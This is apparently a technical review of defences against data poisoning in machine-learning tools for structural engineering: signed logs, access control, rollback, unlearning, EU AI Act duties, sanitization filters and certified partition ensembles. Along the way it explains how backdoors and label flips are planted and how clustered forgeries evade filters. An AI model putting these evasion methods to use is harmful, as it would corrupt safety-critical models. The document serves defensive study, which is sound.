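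Someone who steals a private key can sign anything its owner could. The owner can revoke the key after discovering the theft, but then has to work out which signatures were made before it. Entries in a dated append-only log can settle this. A date inside the signed file is unreliable because the thief can write any date there.

An attacker who controls the training computer may not need a key, because they can edit the program to skip the check. An owner can make this harder by also signing the program and verifying the data on a separate computer. For a similar reason, the agencies recommend secure enclaves, which are isolated parts of a computer that protect data during processing.

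### Federated learning and hidden updates

In federated learning, the central server receives only model updates, so it has no recordings to hash. It can check an owner's signature on an update, but the signature does not show whether the data used to produce the update were poisoned.

*How poisoned data can trick AI* (FIU News, 2025), by the computer scientists Hadi Amini and Ervin Moore, recommends federated learning as a defence against poisoning. They argue that poisoned data from one device does not immediately affect the whole model, but accept that damage is possible if someone compromises the way the server combines the devices' updates.

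If a system combines updates by taking a simple average, one attacker can change the shared model in a single round without interfering with the server. Suppose three bridge authorities send updates of 2, 3 and 40 for one of the model's parameters, and the 40 comes from an attacker. The average is 15, whereas the two honest updates alone would average 2.5.

A server that can see all three updates could use the median, which is 3. Methods like this, which limit the effect of unusual updates, are called robust aggregation. They work only if the server can compare the updates.

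Data owners may not want the server to see their model updates, because an update can reveal something about the data behind it. Secure aggregation hides each update behind random numbers that cancel out when the server adds the updates together. Each pair of owners agrees on a secret number, which one of them adds and the other subtracts. For example, with three owners, A and B could share the number 17, A and C could share 5, and B and C could share 30.

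| Owner | True update | Secret numbers | What the server receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | +17, +5 | 24 |
| B | 3 | −17, +30 | 16 |
| C, the attacker | 40 | −5, −30 | 5 |
| Total | 45 | 0 | 45 |

The server gets the correct total and can calculate the average, but the hidden numbers reveal nothing useful about any single owner. In this example, the attacker's update looks like the smallest of the three, and the median of the hidden numbers, 16, is meaningless.

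The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners recommend federated learning and secure multi-party computation, the family of methods that includes secure aggregation. The limitation they mention is the amount of computation required, but these methods can also hide evidence of a poisoning attack.

Cryptographers have designed ways to combine secrecy with robust aggregation. In one method, each owner sends a zero-knowledge proof along with the hidden update. The server can use the proof to check that the update is below a size limit without seeing the update. With a limit of 5, the attacker in the example could raise the average only to 3.3. But an attacker could still stay below the limit and push the average in the same direction in every round.

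Another method divides the owners into small groups and shows the server only each group's total. Twelve bridge authorities in four groups of three would give four totals, and one extreme total would stand out. The server would then have to discard the two honest updates in that group along with the false one. Group totals would also reveal more about each authority than a single total for all twelve.

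More elaborate systems measure the distances between the hidden updates, so the server can leave out those furthest from the rest without reading them. This takes much more computing and communication, and the distances reveal something about the owners.

We found no tests of these combinations in structural monitoring. The closest federated experiment described earlier used aircraft engines, which are probably more alike than a steel truss and a concrete box girder. Honest updates from different bridges could vary so much that a robust method would either reject those from the only authority with a cable-stayed bridge or have to allow so much variation that it could miss an attacker's updates.

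A dozen public authorities could more simply sign their updates and let an independent auditor see each one under a confidentiality agreement. The auditor would learn something about the condition of their bridges, but the authorities may accept that in order to be able to spot an attacker.

Amini and Moore suggest adding a blockchain, a shared ledger that nobody can alter, and have built a tool that combines one with federated learning. Their article gives no test results. Such a ledger could help authorities that distrust one another agree on who sent each update and when. They could trace a harmful update to the authority that sent it, but not to the forged recording behind it, because that recording never left the authority's own computers. A blockchain would give a single owner who runs the whole monitoring system little more than a signed append-only log would.

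### Signatures that must last as long as the structure

A bridge may stand for a century, and a large quantum computer could one day forge the most common types of signature in use today. Dahme therefore uses ML-DSA, one of NIST's post-quantum standards, which are meant to resist such computers. In October 2026 NIST set 2031 as the date for US federal agencies to move their signatures and said it would disallow the older methods after 2035, according to EconoTimes' *NIST to Disallow Quantum-Vulnerable Cryptography After 2035* (2026). That timetable already looks slow. On 3 December NIST (2026) urged organisations to speed up the change. Two days later Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that they had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, though not in NIST's post-quantum standards, and that they would move their own systems by mid-2027. ML-DSA itself may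 not last a century, as Anthropic published a quantum attack in November on the kind of mathematics behind it. NIST remains confident in the standard, and CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) found that the attack falls far short of breaking it. But the assessment predicts that the attack will improve, and advises users to choose the highest security level they can, combine schemes that rely on different mathematics, and make each scheme easy to replace. The owner of a monitoring archive could sign each Merkle root with two different schemes and sign the old roots again before either becomes unsafe. The recordings themselves need no new signatures as long as SHA-256 remains secure.

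## Access control, version records and recovery

A digital signature shows whose key approved a change to the training data. The organisation still has to decide who may make changes, and what to do when it finds a bad one.

### Who may change the training data

Under the principle of least privilege, each person or program gets only the permissions needed for its job. A bridge's logger, for example, needs to add recordings to the archive but not to alter old ones. Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning Security against Data Poisoning*, recommend applying long-established security rules of this kind to machine learning. Only authorised and trusted users should be able to modify and validate the training data.

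Separation of duties means dividing a task so that nobody can complete it alone. In two-person approval, one person proposes a change, and it takes effect only when a second person accepts it. If a labeller wants to change a recording's label from "damaged" to "healthy", another labeller must first review the evidence and agree.

Suppose five people can each edit the training data alone, and each has a 2 per cent chance a year of losing their password to an intruder. The chance that the intruder gets at least one of the five passwords in a year is 9.6 per cent. If one particular account has to propose a change and another has to approve it, the intruder needs both passwords, and the chance falls to 0.04 per cent. That figure assumes that the two thefts are independent, but a single fake login page sent round the office could capture both passwords.

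The table shows one way to divide permissions in a bridge-monitoring project.

| Role | May read | May write | May approve | May retrain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor technician | Recent recordings from the sensors under repair | Maintenance notes, proposed logger settings | Nothing | No |
| Labeller | Recordings and inspection reports | Proposed labels | Another labeller's proposals | No |
| Data engineer | All training recordings and labels | Proposed changes to the feature script and the list of training records | Logger settings, vendor's updates | No |
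| Model trainer | Approved training data | New models | The data engineer's proposals | Yes, on approved data only |
| Outside vendor | Data from its own equipment, for the length of a job | Software updates, into a holding area | Nothing | No |

A sixth person, an engineer employed by the bridge's owner, approves each new model before it goes into service and keeps the test recordings where the model trainer cannot read them. An intruder with the model trainer's password could therefore submit a bad model but not alter the training data or the test.

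An administrator who can set these permissions alone can grant themselves any of them, so changes to permissions also need two people. In a small firm, one person may do three of the five jobs, but the firm can at least keep the person who edits the data from approving the model.

Cinà and colleagues recommend access control on general security grounds and do not measure how many poisoning attacks it stops.

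### What an append-only log can prove

The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partner agencies recommend a signed database with an append-only ledger of changes, so that no one acting alone can alter the data without leaving a trace. If someone corrects a label, the database keeps the old one too.

A useful log entry might show that at 16:20 on 14 March, account L2 changed the label on recording 20,417 from "damaged" to "healthy", and that account L5 approved the change at 16:21. If the model later misses a crack, investigators can recover the original label, list every other change L2 made, and identify every model trained since the change. The one-minute gap also suggests that L5 reviewed the recording only briefly.

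A log entry identifies an account but not the person who used it. It also covers only what happened inside the database, so if someone shook a sensor, the log would contain the false recording and no true one to restore.

To protect the log itself, the software can include the previous entry's hash in each new entry. Anyone who edits an old entry then has to recalculate all the later hashes to hide the change. An administrator with full control could do that, or could delete the most recent entries. The owner can make such changes detectable by regularly sending the latest hash to an outsider, such as an auditor. If the hash is sent every Friday, the administrator can rewrite at most a week of entries undetected.

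The agencies accept that owners may need to delete old material. An owner who deletes a record could keep its hash, along with the date of the deletion, the reason for it and the names of the people who approved it.

### What an insider can still do

Each job in the table gives its holder some legitimate influence over what the model learns. A labeller can label a doubtful crack "healthy", and if the inspection report is also false, the second labeller will agree in good faith. The data engineer can propose leaving out a week of recordings as too noisy when that week contains the clearest signs of damage. The model trainer can train 20 models on approved data and submit the one that misses a particular kind of damage, which has much the same effect as data poisoning, although it is not data poisoning. Each of these decisions could also be made honestly, and the log would look the same.

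Approval also becomes a formality if the second person rarely finds anything wrong. One remedy is to have an independent engineer relabel some recordings without seeing the existing labels. Suppose an insider has given false labels to 50 of 10,000 recordings. If the engineer relabels 200 chosen at random, the chance of including at least one of the 50 is 64 per cent. With 500, it is 92 per cent. A single wrong label would probably pass for a mistake, though, unless the engineer checked more of the same person's work.

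Cinà and colleagues suggest randomising who collects data, and when and where they collect it. A bridge owner could assign inspectors at random each year, so that a dishonest inspector could not count on reporting on the same bridge every time.

These measures fail if the whole organisation benefits from the false data. At Kobe Steel, executives knew about the falsification, so a second signature from a colleague would have added little protection. The second approver would have had to come from outside the company.

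### The Institution's advice

The Institution of Structural Engineers gives three pieces of advice that are relevant to poisoning, although it offers only one of them for that purpose. One is that firms should use version control, which stores each successive state of a dataset, so that they can return to "a previous working version" if bad data gets in.

Restoring an earlier version works well for data errors that someone notices quickly. It also helps against an attacker if the firm knows roughly when the attack began and the attacker could not edit the stored versions. A firm should therefore keep old versions where the people who edit the current one cannot change them. When choosing which version to restore, it also needs a better test than whether the version worked, because one with a backdoor would seem to work too.

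The Institution also asks firms to define who can use their datasets, including whether to admit engineers from the whole company or only certain teams, and whether to include data scientists and university partners. It is concerned that someone with uncontrolled access could recreate a building's plans with malicious intent. Restricting who can read the data addresses that concern, but preventing poisoning requires restricting who can add or change data. A firm could follow the Institution's advice by limiting a dataset to one team of 30 engineers and still let all 30 change any number in it.

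Some tools gather information from past projects in a single database. The Institution's third suggestion is not to use them for nationally critical infrastructure, rail and motorway bridges, hospitals, banks, government buildings or power stations. The concern is again theft, because criminals could use the layouts. The Institution's *Artificial intelligence implementation checklist* is less strict and allows such tools on sensitive projects if they are "properly secured".

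Not using a model on a hospital protects the hospital from the model's errors, whatever caused them. This is the strongest of the three measures for the structures it covers, but it does not protect ordinary offices and apartment blocks, where a collapse can also kill many people. If owners of major bridges applied the same rule to monitoring, they would have to give up the technology where they need it most.

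### Recovering from an attack

Suppose a bridge owner retrains a damage classifier every month, and an inspector finds a crack that the classifier has missed for weeks. The owner should first stop the retraining and copy the data, the models and the log before anyone changes them. Until the cause is clear, inspectors have to check the bridge for damage themselves.

Engineers next need to find the first bad version. If the owner has kept 60 monthly models, they can start by testing the middle one. If it also misses the crack, they test earlier models next; otherwise, they test later ones. Each test halves the number of candidates, so six tests are enough. This method works only if the fault, once introduced, persists in every later version and the test can reveal it. If the fault is a backdoor with an unknown trigger, all 60 models will pass.

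A model may first fail the test months after the first poisoned recording enters the dataset. Suppose an attacker has added 40 poisoned recordings a month since January, and the backdoor needs 250 to work. At the end of June the dataset contains 240, and the model passes the test. At the end of July it contains 280, and the model fails. If the owner goes back to the June dataset, the attacker needs to add only ten more recordings to restore the backdoor. Engineers should therefore trace the poisoned recordings found in July to an account or sensor, then check everything else from that source, however old.

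The owner should then roll back the data, along with the labels, the feature script, the alarm threshold and the list that divides training from test recordings, because an attacker could have altered any of them. After checking the recordings made since the attack, the owner can restore the genuine ones. If the system retrains only on recordings that its own model accepted, the poisoned model will have helped choose the later recordings, so a model from before the attack should screen them again.

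Engineers should retrain the model from scratch on the cleaned data. If they start from the poisoned model's parameters, the backdoor may survive.

Replacing a poisoned model does not correct the decisions that people already made with it. The Institution of Structural Engineers advises firms to have a way to shut down unsafe AI tools and to track projects that may contain undetected errors from them. To track these projects, a firm needs to record which model version it used for each decision. A bridge owner can run the clean model on every recording that the poisoned one classified as healthy, and send inspectors wherever the results differ.

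A design firm has to recalculate members, and it can start with those that have the least spare capacity. If the poisoned model overstated capacity by up to 20 per cent, a column with a predicted capacity of 1,200 kN may carry only 1,000 kN, which is still adequate if the design requires no more than that. The firm can therefore first recalculate columns whose required capacity is more than 83 per cent of the predicted capacity, starting with those not yet built.

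### When nobody knows the date of entry

Rollback works only if a clean version still exists. If a firm keeps old versions for 12 months and the poisoned records entered the dataset 18 months ago, every stored version contains them. Keeping versions for longer helps, but going further back also discards more valid data. A bridge owner who returns to a dataset from five years ago loses five winters of recordings, and the model may then raise false alarms in cold weather.

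Design data can be poisoned before the dataset exists. If a researcher published a false column test in 2015 and a team copied it into a new database in 2025, the false test is in the first version, so the team has to search by source instead of by date. It could retrain the model several times, leaving out one publication at a time, and see which omission changes the predictions for the suspect type of column. A large change would not prove that the omitted publication is false, because it may be the only one that tested such columns. Removing a source can also harm the model if that source supplied many of the tests, as one publication did for the rack columns.

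### Can a model unlearn poisoned records?

Machine unlearning is meant to make a trained model behave as if certain records had never been in its training data, without retraining it from scratch. Much of the research began with privacy laws that let people demand the deletion of their data. Unlearning would be pointless for a model trained on a table of 105 column tests, because retraining takes minutes at most. It could matter for a large image or language model that a firm cannot afford to retrain.

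One common method, gradient ascent, reverses the usual training step:

θ′ = θ + α·∇L(P; θ)

Here θ stands for the model's parameters, P for the known poisoned records, L for the model's error on them and α for the step size. The step moves the parameters in the direction that increases the error, the opposite of normal training.

The earlier bridge classifier, whose trigger was a faint tone, shows why this is delicate. Poisoning had given the tone a weight of −3, where 0 would be harmless, and more clean recordings would not change it. Gradient ascent would raise the weight, but nothing in the formula would stop it at 0. If the weight reached +3, the classifier would report damage whenever it detected the tone. The poisoned recordings also contain real frequency drops, so in a classifier that learns all its weights, the same steps would change its response to those drops.

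Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, tested eight unlearning methods on an image classifier and a small language model. They gave each method the complete list of poisoned records, which made the task easier, and allowed it up to a tenth of the computation of the original training. None consistently matched retraining without the poisoned records.

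In one experiment, they poisoned 2.5 per cent of 50,000 training images to lower the classifier's general accuracy.

| Treatment | Accuracy on test images |
|---|---|
| None | 69.6% |
| Retraining without the poisoned images | 89.2% |
| Further training on the clean images | 86.7% |
| Retraining only the last layers | 43.3% |
| Gradient ascent on the poisoned images | 10.0% |

Gradient ascent left the classifier no better than guessing among the ten image classes. Further training on clean images recovered most of the lost accuracy but typically failed against targeted poisoning. An owner who judged the repair by overall accuracy could therefore put a model back into service with the targeted error still in it.

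Pawelczyk and colleagues suggest two reasons for the failures. Poisoned records move a model's parameters further than ordinary records do, so undoing the change takes more computation. They also move the parameters in directions that clean data hardly affects, like the weight on the tone. Experiments on simple linear models supported both explanations.

Defenders rarely have a complete list of poisoned records. To study the effect of an incomplete list, Goel, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, added a trigger to 500 of 50,000 training images and gave those images a false label. Retraining without the identified images brought no improvement until defenders had found at least 80 per cent of the poisoned ones. When they found fewer, the more than 100 poisoned images left in the data were enough to teach the model the backdoor again. Full retraining, the standard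 that other methods try to match, therefore cannot be relied on to remove a backdoor when some poisoned records have not been found.

Selective Synaptic Dampening did better. It shrinks the parameters that matter far more to the known poisoned records than to the rest. It removed the backdoor when the defenders knew only 50 of the 500 images, but the classifier's accuracy on other images fell by about nine percentage points. Schoepf and Foster (2024) improved the method in *Potion* and cut the average loss of accuracy in their own tests from 5.68 to 1.41 per cent.

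The original method failed completely when Goel and colleagues swapped the labels of half the cats and dogs in the training data. They found that the backdoor depended strongly on a few parameters, whereas the confusion between cats and dogs was spread over many. Label flips in a damage classifier may resemble the cat and dog swap. On medical tissue scans with only two possible labels, a method that removes backdoors by pushing the model away from the false label worked well even with an incomplete list, because the only other label was the right one. A classifier that chooses between "healthy" and "damaged" has the same advantage, though these experiments did not include structural data.

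Later results are mixed. *MUBox* (2025), a comparison of unlearning methods, found that their success varied greatly with the type and setting of the attack, even when the defenders had identified the poisoned data. *Fully Decentralized Certified Unlearning* (2025) covers models that several owners train together without a central server. It reports that, on two standard image datasets, its method cut a backdoor's success rate from more than 90 per cent to about 10 per cent, the same as retraining from scratch.

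*Detect, Unlearn, Restore* (2026) applied gradient ascent to a model that summarises text. To limit damage to the model, the researchers took at most 50 small steps and checked the quality of its summaries every ten. If quality fell below 95 per cent of the original, they restored the previous copy. With about 1,000 poisoned examples, this took 30 to 40 minutes on one graphics processor, and summary quality fell by less than 0.006 on a scale from 0 to 1. Such checks protect the model's usefulness, but defenders need a separate test for whether the poisoned behaviour has gone.

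*Position* (2026), a critique of how researchers use the term "unlearning", repeats that existing methods often fail to remove poisoned behaviour, but it relies on the results of Pawelczyk and colleagues and so is not independent evidence. For now, an owner could use unlearning to reduce the risk from a large model while preparing a replacement. An owner of a small structural model should retrain it instead.

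### Legal duties in the European Union

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be accurate, robust and secure, and it explicitly mentions data poisoning. Where appropriate, these systems must have measures to prevent, detect and respond to attempts to manipulate their training data or pre-trained components, such as a downloaded model, and to limit the effects. Developers of systems that keep learning in use must also address feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence later inputs.

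The article's general security rule refers to attempts by "unauthorised third parties". An employee who poisons data they are authorised to change does not obviously fit that description, although the passage on poisoning does not specify who the attacker must be.

These duties apply only to high-risk systems, which fall into two groups. According to the law firm ADVANT Nctm, the first group covers products under the EU laws listed in Annex I of the Act, and safety components of those products, if they need a third-party conformity assessment. Another firm, William Fry, gives examples that include machinery, toys, radio equipment, medical devices, cars and aircraft. The second group covers uses listed in Annex III. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard says these include use as a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity.

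A tool that sizes columns for an office building does not fit easily into either group, because it is not part of a product like those in William Fry's examples and nobody uses it to run traffic or a water supply. Most structural design tools are therefore probably not high-risk under the Act, even if their errors could be serious.

Bridge monitoring is harder to classify. A system that closes a road bridge when it detects damage could well count as a safety component in road traffic. Railways are not in the Annex III list, so a system on a railway bridge could qualify only through the product laws.

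The vendor's description of a system also affects whether the high-risk rules apply. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the Act, explains that an AI system has a safety function if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. Systems intended only to improve performance or efficiency do not qualify. A vendor who sells a monitoring system as a warning against collapse is therefore more likely to face the high-risk rules than one who sells similar software for planning maintenance. The European Commission has drafted guidelines with examples of what should count as high-risk, but ADVANT Nctm notes that such guidelines are not legally binding.

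The amending regulation also postponed the high-risk rules. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for AI in products under Annex I. The rules were delayed partly because the technical standards were late. By October 2026 the standards bodies had published only one, on quality management.

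As of December 2026, Article 15 does not yet bind the vendor of a monitoring system, even one that is clearly high-risk. A bridge owner who wants protection sooner can use the contract to require, for example, access to the log of data changes, a clean copy of each earlier dataset, and prompt notice if the vendor finds poisoned records.

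## Validating the data and the trained model

False figures from authorised staff, like those at KYB, pass both access control and signature checks. To catch such figures, a model's owner has to compare them with something the forger did not control.

### Checking the records before training

The simplest check rejects impossible values, such as a negative width or a failure load entered in newtons instead of kilonewtons. It catches many data errors, but an attacker can forge values that pass it, as Müller and colleagues did.

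A check on combinations of values is stricter. Engineers can estimate the load that crushes a short reinforced concrete column from the strength of its materials:

N = 0.85·f_c·(A − A_s) + f_y·A_s

Here f_c and f_y are the strengths of the concrete and the steel, A is the column's cross-sectional area and A_s is the area of steel in it. For a column 200 mm square, with concrete of 30 N/mm² and four 16 mm bars of 500 N/mm² steel, this gives about 1,400 kN. A forged failure load of 1,900 kN would stand out because it is 36 per cent higher, even if larger columns in the same table carry that much. One of 1,550 kN is 11 per cent higher and would probably pass as a strong specimen.

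The tolerance has to be widest where the formula is least accurate, as with jacketed columns. A formula check on these columns would either reject many genuine tests or accept moderate forgeries. A finite element model of each specimen might allow a narrower tolerance, as long as its inputs do not come from the suspect table.

Duplicates matter in monitoring because an attacker can resend an old recording of the undamaged bridge under a new date. Comparing hashes finds exact copies, but if the attacker adds a little noise, the software has to compare the signals themselves. Traffic and wind never repeat exactly, so two recordings that match almost point for point are suspicious. Duplicates are harder to judge in column test data because laboratories often cast several identical specimens and get similar results.

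A frequency shift at only one of several neighbouring accelerometers is suspicious, but agreement between them is weak evidence that the data are sound if they all share a logger with a false sampling rate. Mains hum can reveal this error if the sensors pick it up. If the stated rate is one per cent too high, 50 Hz hum will appear at 50.5 Hz.

A crack in one member usually lowers some natural frequencies more than others, and a finite element model can predict that pattern. If a recording labelled "healthy" matches the pattern for a severed member, an engineer should inspect that member before anyone trains on the recording. If every frequency has shifted by the same percentage, a timing error is more likely than a crack.

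To find a false label on a believable recording, an engineer has to recheck the inspection evidence. In the earlier example, with 50 false labels among 10,000, relabelling 200 recordings at random would find only one on average. It is better to relabel "healthy" recordings with the largest frequency drops. If the 500 with the largest drops include all 50 false labels, relabelling 200 of those at random would find 20 on average, which may be enough to show that the false labels came from the same person.

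| Check | Poisoned records it should catch | Poisoned records it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Units and ranges | Impossible or extreme values | Values inside the limits |
| Duplicates | Old recordings sent again, clusters of near-identical forgeries | Forgeries that differ from one another |
| Neighbouring sensors | Changes to one sensor | Changes at a shared logger or gateway |
| Mechanics or a finite element model | Values that clearly contradict the structure | Errors smaller than the calculation's own, false inputs that the calculation also uses |
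| Independent relabelling | Label flips | Clean-label poisoning, labels that rest on a false inspection report |

### Trimming the records that fit worst

Statistical filters identify records that are inconsistent with the rest, which requires no knowledge of structural engineering. Jagielski and colleagues designed one for regression, TRIM, alongside their attacks. The user specifies the number of forged records to expect, p, out of a total of N. The program fits a model to N − p records chosen at random, calculates the error of all N records under that model, and keeps the N − p with the smallest errors. It then fits a new model to those records and repeats these steps until the result stops changing.

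The earlier example had ten honest tests on the line 10x and one forged test at x = 10 with a load of 200. To keep the arithmetic short, suppose TRIM starts from a fit to all eleven tests, with a slope of 12.06. The forged test lies 79 above this line, and no honest test lies more than 21 below it. TRIM drops the forged test, and the slope returns to 10.

| Forged tests added to the ten honest ones | Slope without TRIM | Forgeries TRIM expects | Slope with TRIM |
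|---|---|---|---|
| One at x = 10, load 200 | 12.06 | 1 | 10.00 |
| Three on the line 13x, at x = 8, 9 and 10 | 11.17 | 3 | 10.00 |
| The same three | 11.17 | 1 | 10.82 |
| Six on the line 13x, two each at x = 8, 9 and 10 | 11.68 | 6 | 12.83 |

In the last row, TRIM makes the model worse. Six forged tests pull the first line up so far that, at x = 10, the genuine test lies 16.8 from it and the forged tests only 13.2. TRIM therefore discards some genuine tests of large columns, which moves the line closer to the forged tests. By the end it has discarded the genuine tests of the six largest columns and kept every forged test, so the overestimate grows from 17 to 28 per cent.

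The genuine tests would still have given a better fit, because they lie exactly on a line. TRIM could find them by starting from several random subsets and keeping the fit with the smallest error. In practice, however, genuine test results scatter, and an attacker can make forged results agree closely with each other, so the fit with the smallest error may be the one to the forged tests.

Jagielski and colleagues proved a limit on the damage. If the attacker adds α forged records for each honest one, and TRIM finds the best possible subset, then for ordinary linear regression

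error with TRIM ≤ error without poisoning / (1 − α)

where both errors are mean squared errors. With 20 forged tests and 100 honest ones, the error can grow by at most a quarter. However, the left side covers only a group of honest records, here 80 of the 100. The guarantee does not say which 80. The other 20 could be the slender columns that a dishonest contractor wants the model to overrate.

In the researchers' experiments, TRIM kept the error within 1 per cent of an unpoisoned model's on all three datasets, and it took about 0.02 seconds on the house-price dataset. Older methods for handling outliers did much worse. One, Huber regression, raised the error of a house-price model to more than three times what it was with no defence. But the researchers gave TRIM the exact number of records they had forged, which no real owner would know.

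Müller and colleagues measured the effect of guessing the number of forged records wrong. TRIM leaves forged records in if the guess is too low and removes genuine records that the model needs if it is too high. Their version, iTrim, tries several guesses and stops when removing more records no longer lowers the training error much. In the example with one forged test, the mean squared error falls from 722 to 0 when TRIM removes one record, and removing a second doesn't change it.

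On the warfarin data with 2 per cent of records forged, iTrim reduced the median model's average error from 11.07 to 8.51, close to the 8.49 without poisoning. It also outperformed TRIM across 26 datasets when both assumed that up to 14 per cent of the data might be forged. The forged values lay at the far end of the plausible range, so removing them caused a sharp fall in error. Removing forgeries closer to the genuine records would cause a less obvious fall.

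Wen, Zhao and colleagues (2020) proposed a defence called Proda in *With Great Dispersion Comes Greater Resilience*. It fits models to many small random groups of records, because at least one group is likely to contain no forgeries. If a fifth of the records are forged, a random group of five has no forgeries about a third of the time, and 20 such groups will almost certainly include one without any. Proda then retrains each model on the records that fit it best and chooses the retrained model with the smallest error. Wen and colleagues also point out that TRIM could take exponentially long in the worst case, although Jagielski and colleagues never needed more than a few dozen rounds.

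Carnerero-Cano and colleagues (2026) tested these filters against the stealthy attacks described earlier. In one artificial example, TRIM began to miss forged records when they made up about 24 per cent of the data, even though it was given their number. On real data, TRIM and Proda usually worked well when the poisoned share was low and failed when it was high.

Carnerero-Cano and colleagues therefore built a filter called BayesClean, which also estimates how uncertain each prediction is. It rejects records outside a band around the prediction. Forged records that contradict honest ones increase the estimated uncertainty and widen the band. BayesClean can be used without knowing what share of the records is poisoned, and it did better than most other filters when that share exceeded 20 to 30 per cent. All the filters were less effective at protecting neural networks.

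### Looking for backdoors in a classifier's data

In a classifier, a poisoned recording may look normal but leave a trace in the network's internal description of it. The spectral signature method, which *Not All Poisons are Created Equal* (2022) credits to Tran and colleagues (2018), looks for that trace among all the records that share a label. It calculates their average description, finds the direction in which they vary most, and gives each record the score

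score = ((h − h̄)·v)²

where h is the record's description, h̄ is the average and v is the direction. The owner removes the records with the highest scores and trains again.

The earlier bridge classifier can illustrate the filter if its two inputs, the frequency drop d and the tone t, stand in for the network's description of each recording. Among 100 recordings labelled "healthy", 95 are genuine, with d = 0 and t = 0, and five are poisoned, with d = 2 and t = 1. The average is d = 0.1 and t = 0.05. Each genuine recording scores 0.0125 and each poisoned one scores 4.51, about 360 times as much, so the filter separates them easily.

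Real recordings also vary with the weather. If the description includes a third number that temperature moves up or down by 3, temperature causes most of the variation, so the filter scores recordings by temperature rather than by the tone. A bridge owner could reduce the problem by comparing recordings made at similar temperatures.

*Not All Poisons are Created Equal* notes that filters of this kind assume poisoned records lie far from clean ones, so attackers can break them by designing poisoned records that lie close to clean ones. Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) showed how in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, where they tested five filters on simple linear classifiers. Two measured how far a record lies from the centre of its class, one measured the model's error on the record, one flagged unusual combinations of features, and one measured the distance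 to the record's fifth-nearest neighbour.

The earlier attacks tested against these filters all failed, but the paper's new attacks got through. Adding 3 per cent poisoned records raised a spam filter's error rate from 3 to 24 per cent and that of a film review classifier from 12 to 29 per cent.

The nearest-neighbour filter removes a lone forged record because the record's nearest neighbours are far away. If the attacker puts six forged records close together, each has five near neighbours and all six pass. Koh and colleagues searched for the most harmful records that the filters based on class centres would accept. To get past the error filter, they first chose the false model they wanted and then designed records that fitted it, so the victim's model had a low error on those records once it had learned from them.

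These attackers knew the clean data, the test data and the training method, which is more than most would know. Koh and colleagues also found that an attack can concentrate on as few as two distinct points without losing strength. None of the five filters checked for near-duplicates, and one that did might catch such clusters. Their datasets were also too large for anyone to read, and a forged record that passes an automatic filter can still look odd to an expert. An engineer can go through 105 column tests in a few days, though not ten years of vibration data.

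### Training with a guarantee

Filters miss poisoned records that resemble clean ones. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) limits the effect of any one record without needing to identify the poisoned ones. It splits the training data into separate parts, trains one model on each part and takes the most common prediction. A poisoned record can corrupt only the model trained on its part.

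Suppose a bridge owner splits the data into 101 parts, and the models vote 70 to 31 that a recording shows damage. If an attacker corrupts 19 of the 70, the vote becomes 51 to 50 and the answer stays the same. With 20, it becomes 50 to 51 and the attacker wins. In general, the vote withstands

r = (a − b) / 2, rounded down

corrupted models, where a is the number of votes for the winner and b the number for the runner-up. In some cases the rule for breaking ties lowers r by one. The guarantee holds for any poisoned record, however cleverly the attacker designed it. The owner also gets a separate figure for each recording, and could send an inspector whenever the vote is close.

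Software assigns each record to a part using a number calculated from the record's content. Adding or deleting a record affects one part, but altering a record can affect two, because the altered version may be assigned to a different part from the original. Ten altered records could corrupt 20 models, so the guarantee in the example covers only nine. If the owner calculates the number from the recording alone, flipping a label does not move the recording to another part, and the guarantee covers 19 flips.

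Levine and Feizi further improved protection against label flips by training each model on all the inputs without labels, and on the labels from only its own part of the data. This works only if the inputs are genuine. A bridge owner is in roughly this position if the loggers sign their recordings but the owner doubts the inspectors' labels.

The table gives some of their results for CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small training photographs, and for about 39,000 photographs of traffic signs. The last column shows how many poisoned records at least half of the test images were certain to withstand. In the rows for any poisoning, an altered record counts as two.

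| Data and type of poisoning | Parts | Accuracy without an attack | Guaranteed for half the images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, any poisoning | 50 | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10, any poisoning | 250 | 55.7% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10, label flips only | 50 | 90.9% | 25 |
| CIFAR-10, label flips only | 1,000 | 89.0% | 392 |
| Traffic signs, any poisoning | 50 | 89.2% | 20 |
| Traffic signs, any poisoning | 100 | 55.9% | 4 |

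Splitting the data into more parts does not always give more protection, because each model learns from less data and makes more mistakes, so the right answer gets fewer votes. The guarantee of nine records out of 50,000 is also small, although it covers the worst case and a real attack might need many more.

Wang and Feizi (2023) report in *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* that the guarantee also covers backdoors, as long as the trigger would not fool models trained on clean data. By using smaller networks for smaller parts of the data, they trained 16 models in 2.9 hours, compared with 5.3 hours for one large model on all the data. Classifying 50,000 images took 78 seconds instead of 14, but that would not matter for a bridge that produces one recording an hour.

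### Why the guarantee is hard to use on structures

The main difficulty is the small number of damage examples. Suppose an archive contains 60 recordings of damage and the owner spreads them at random over 101 parts. About 56 parts will get none, and the models trained on those parts can only output "healthy". Those models would form a majority, so the system would never report damage.

Wang and Feizi suggest estimating the largest useful number of parts by dividing the amount of data by the amount one model needs. If a damage classifier needs 20 examples of damage, 60 examples allow three parts. A majority vote among three models can overcome only one corrupted model.

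*Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) offers some help for small datasets. The basic guarantee assumes that one false label can change a model's vote, but a robust model may withstand several. Suppose nine models vote 7 to 2, and each of the seven needs at least five false labels to change its vote. The basic guarantee covers two label flips. But an attacker must change three votes to reverse the result, which takes at least 15 flips, so a guarantee that includes each model's robustness covers 14. With robust models, the new method gave stronger guarantees when the data was split into few parts than the old one did with many. The method covers only label flips, and its exact calculation applies only to very wide neural networks.

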